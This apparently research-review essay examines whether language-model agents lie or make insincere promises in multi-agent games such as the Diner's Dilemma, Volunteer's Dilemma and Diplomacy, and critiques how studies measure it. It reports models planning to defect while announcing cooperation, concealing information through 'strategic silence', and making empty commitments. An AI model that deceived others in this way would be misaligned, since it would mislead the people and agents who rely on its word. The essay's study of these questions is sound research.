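| Public Goods | 25.5 (92.2) | 19.8 (91.9) | 87.6 (94.6) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3 (75.8) | 0 (none) | 25.0 (75.2) |

In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a bill equally. The expensive dish is worth $10 to the person who eats it and costs $8, while the cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner gains $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But any one diner gains $3.80 more by ordering the expensive dish, because the others pay most of the extra cost.

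In almost every round, GPT-5.2 planned to order the expensive dish, announced the cheap one and then ordered the expensive one. If a written plan shows what a model intends, these announcements were as insincere as Germany's promise in the planned stab. It is less clear that they deceived anyone. After each round, the agents in these groups rated their trust in one another from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5, and the average was 1.17. Most announcements after the first round were therefore more like the promise that England never believed.

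In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a player who volunteers gets nothing. A player who doesn't volunteer gets $1 if someone else does, but loses $5 if nobody does. GPT-5.2 broke 29.2% of its announcements in this game, but only 4.5% of those breaks were premeditated. Shi suggests that it sincerely announced it would volunteer, then saw that others had offered too and decided it wasn't needed. If so, it changed its mind. It couldn't warn the others because the agents couldn't send messages after the announcements, so its silence was no more deceptive than Germany's when Germany changes its mind after the talks have ended.

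The same model can plan nearly all of its broken announcements in one game and almost none in another. Its honesty can also change within a game. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in each later round. It continued to order the expensive dish but usually announced it truthfully, so it became more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group and nobody gains by misleading the others, Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements.

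### Llama's expensive announcements

Llama broke slightly more of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma than GPT-5.2 did, but in the opposite direction, announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. Its agents gained $2.99 each on average, almost the most that a whole group can achieve. Each expensive order lowers the group's average gain by 20 cents, so $2.99 is possible only if nearly everyone ordered the cheap dish, although Shi's thesis describes the dishes the other way round.

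Llama's plans nearly always differed from its announcements, so the announcements were lies by the usual definition if Llama meant the others to believe them. They weren't false promises, though, because one of Searle's conditions for a promise is that the listener wants the thing done, and the other diners didn't want Llama to increase the bill. "I'll have the expensive dish" is closer to a warning, and the others were better off because Llama didn't act on it. A test that compares only announcements and actions gives Llama and GPT-5.2 nearly the same score, although Llama lowered everyone's bill by departing from its announcements and GPT-5.2 raised it.

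The researchers also put different models in the same group. When one Llama agent announced first in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents, it averaged $0.82 a round and they averaged $2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged $0.02 and they averaged $2.62. According to *When Agents Lie*, Llama behaves as if announcements were binding and orders the cheap dish when the others announce it, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as nonbinding.

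The paper's figures fit this explanation poorly. If the other four always order the expensive dish, a lone diner gets $2 by doing the same and loses $1.80 by ordering the cheap one. Llama's averages then imply that it ordered the cheap dish about 31% of the time with GPT-5.2 and 52% of the time with Claude, and the other agents' averages match those rates. But GPT-5.2 broke 79% of its announcements in these groups, so it usually announced the cheap dish, while Claude broke 14%, so it usually announced the expensive one. Llama was *more* likely to order the cheap dish when the others had announced the expensive one, as it was when it played with copies of itself. It also broke about half of its own announcements in both groups.

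The experiment shows that a model can do well among copies of itself and badly among other models. But Llama's losses, at least to Claude, seem to have come from ordering the cheap dish too often, not from trusting promises that the others broke.

### When agents can stay silent

An agent that has to announce something can't hide its plan without lying. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed the requirement to make an announcement. They placed four copies of GPT-5.4 in a simulated world with four regions and a shared settlement that needed food and water. Each agent saw only what happened in its own region. In each of ten rounds, it wrote a private plan, sent public or private messages or stayed silent, and then chose an action. The prompts didn't mention honesty, deception or strategy.

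In some games, every agent's goal was to keep the settlement alive. In others, each agent's goal was to end with the most resources, and a third set mixed the two goals. The researchers checked messages against what the sender had seen, and used a language model to judge whether the sender's plan contained the deception. The middle two columns below give percentages of all agent turns.

| Agents' goals | Messages classed as deceptive | Turns with planned deception | Turns with unplanned deception | Planned cases with no deceptive message |
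|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 28.7% | 4.8% | 20.1% | 61.1% |
| Mixed | 19.3% | 10.2% | 12.2% | 85.2% |
| All competitive | 21.7% | 24.7% | 6.2% | 92.9% |

Competitive agents planned to deceive about five times as often as cooperative ones, but they nearly always did it by withholding information, which the researchers call *strategic silence*. Competitive agents also sent about half as many messages as cooperative ones.

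Whether such silence is deception depends on the definition. An agent that finds gold and tells nobody keeps the others in the dark, which Fallis and Lewis distinguish from misleading them. If the agent had earlier reported that there was no gold and let the others keep relying on that report, its silence would be more like Germany's after Germany changed its mind. Many of the planned cases may therefore be secrecy rather than deception.

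The rates for deceptive messages are also hard to interpret. As Shi explains in the thesis, a message counts as a fabrication if it describes a region the sender never visited, even if the sender accurately passes on another agent's report. Cooperative agents exchanged the most messages and so had more reports to pass on, which may help explain why their rate was the highest. The agents could also make promises, but the classification covered only what they reported seeing.

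Despite these problems, the study gives a good reason not to treat the premeditation rates from the Diner's Dilemma as a general property of language models. Those rates came from games in which every agent had to announce an action. When agents could stay silent, most of the concealment they planned involved no false statement. But the model, the goals and the game also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of allowing silence.

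### Whether a written plan is an intention

The prompts in the earlier study may also have raised the premeditation rates. Each model had to state what it planned to do and, separately, what it would say in public, which suggests that the two might differ. The model then saw its plan again before making its announcement and before acting. Shi accepts that when a procedure includes a stage for planning deception, "agents use it". The researchers also warn that the plans are self-reports and may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

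The plans still have some value as evidence. The prompts invited models to plan a difference between words and actions but didn't require one, and the responses varied greatly from game to game. Given the same questions, Claude never planned to break an announcement in the Weakest Link, and GPT-5.2 very rarely planned to in the Volunteer's Dilemma. If the plans had merely echoed the wording of the prompts, they should have been more alike.

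The written plan is arguably also part of the intention itself. The researchers called the model separately for each stage, so the plan carried the model's earlier decision forward to the announcement and the action. Human intentions similarly settle a question in advance and guide what people do later. Philosophers could still deny that a language model has intentions in the full sense, but a plan that reliably guided the model's conduct would fill much of the role that matters to England when it asks what Germany intends.

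Researchers could test whether a model's plans guide its actions by editing the plans. Suppose GPT-5.2 plans to order the expensive dish, and the researchers change "expensive" to "cheap" before showing it the plan again. If it then orders the cheap dish, the plan guides its action. If it still orders the expensive dish, something else determined the choice, and the plan at most described it.

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention suggests another test. Before GPT-5.2 announces its dish, the researchers could tell it that the other diners' orders are already final. If it then truthfully announces the expensive dish, that is good evidence that it meant its earlier announcements to influence the others. If it still announces the cheap dish, influencing them can't be the whole explanation.

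The existing results are fairly good evidence that GPT-5.2 intended to order the expensive dish when it announced the cheap one. They are weaker evidence that it intended to mislead anyone, because it kept making the same announcement after several rounds in which the agents had stopped trusting one another. An insincere promise requires only an intention to act differently from what was announced, while the usual definition of lying also requires an intention to mislead.

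### Promises in full games of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a harder test than these small games because players choose whether to promise anything, and a promise can concern any of dozens of moves. The broken promises that Duffy and colleagues counted could be planned betrayals, changes of mind or failed orders. Their software gives each model a private strategic diary, which might help distinguish these cases, but they compared only messages with orders when they analyzed promises.

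The count also depends heavily on the judge models. If a model seemed to make several promises at once, the researchers kept only the one that the first judge was most confident about. To check the method, they ran GPT-4o on 50 messages at three settings that control how much its answers vary. The three versions agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance. Since all three were the same model, they could also have made the same mistakes. Comparing the results with human judgments would have been a better check.

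In another study, *SPIN-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet assessed 1,864 Diplomacy messages and found that every model's messages matched its stated objectives more than 98% of the time. This does not show that the models were honest, because a false message can also serve an objective. For example, if Germany's objective is to take Norway, an insincere promise to go to Sweden would match that objective.

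Every's more colourful account of its own games, which involved 18 models, describes OpenAI's o3 as scheming and manipulating other models, and Claude as often choosing peace over victory. Such descriptions are useful for deciding what to test, but they don't establish how often either model made promises it meant to break. A model's reputation from one game also may not hold in another. A later Claude model kept every announcement in the Weakest Link but broke most of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

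A better test would combine Diplomacy with the July experiment. Researchers could record a model's planned orders before each message and again when the talks ended, then compare both with its final orders. To avoid suggesting deception, they could ask only for the orders, not for what the model intends to say about them. They could also check whether the software rejected an order, since models in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark issued invalid orders 6% to 14% of the time.

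### Tests of newer models

Newer models have since come out, so these rates describe particular versions, not what language models do now. Tests from October and November 2026 include some of the newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The tests cover different situations, but they show several ways a model's actions can differ from its words.

*From Apology to Action* (2026) describes repeated games in which agents could apologise and propose cooperation. In one, Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while its partner cooperated. In another, it described the defecting option as cooperation, which looks like a misunderstanding of the game. A model that sincerely promises to cooperate but defects because it misunderstands the game makes the same kind of error as a Germany player who enters the wrong order.

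Some agents announce their hostile moves. In a game from *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), an agent told its partner, "I'm playing Defect this round", and said it hoped they could cooperate afterwards. Both soon cooperated again. A count of defections would include this agent even though it did what it said it would do.

Tang and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1 Sol for empty commitments. It failed in 4.4% of its responses in the setting where the small models failed in 46%. Its rate was lower mostly because it declined or asked a question instead of promising. Even when it had a suitable tool, it sometimes promised to act without using the tool. GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own responses, so its low failure rate needs an independent check.

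Models can also be mistaken about when a promise ends. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them from it. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped promises when anyone told them to. If such a model played Germany, Russia could tell it to forget its promise to England about Sweden, and it might do so without having planned to deceive anyone.
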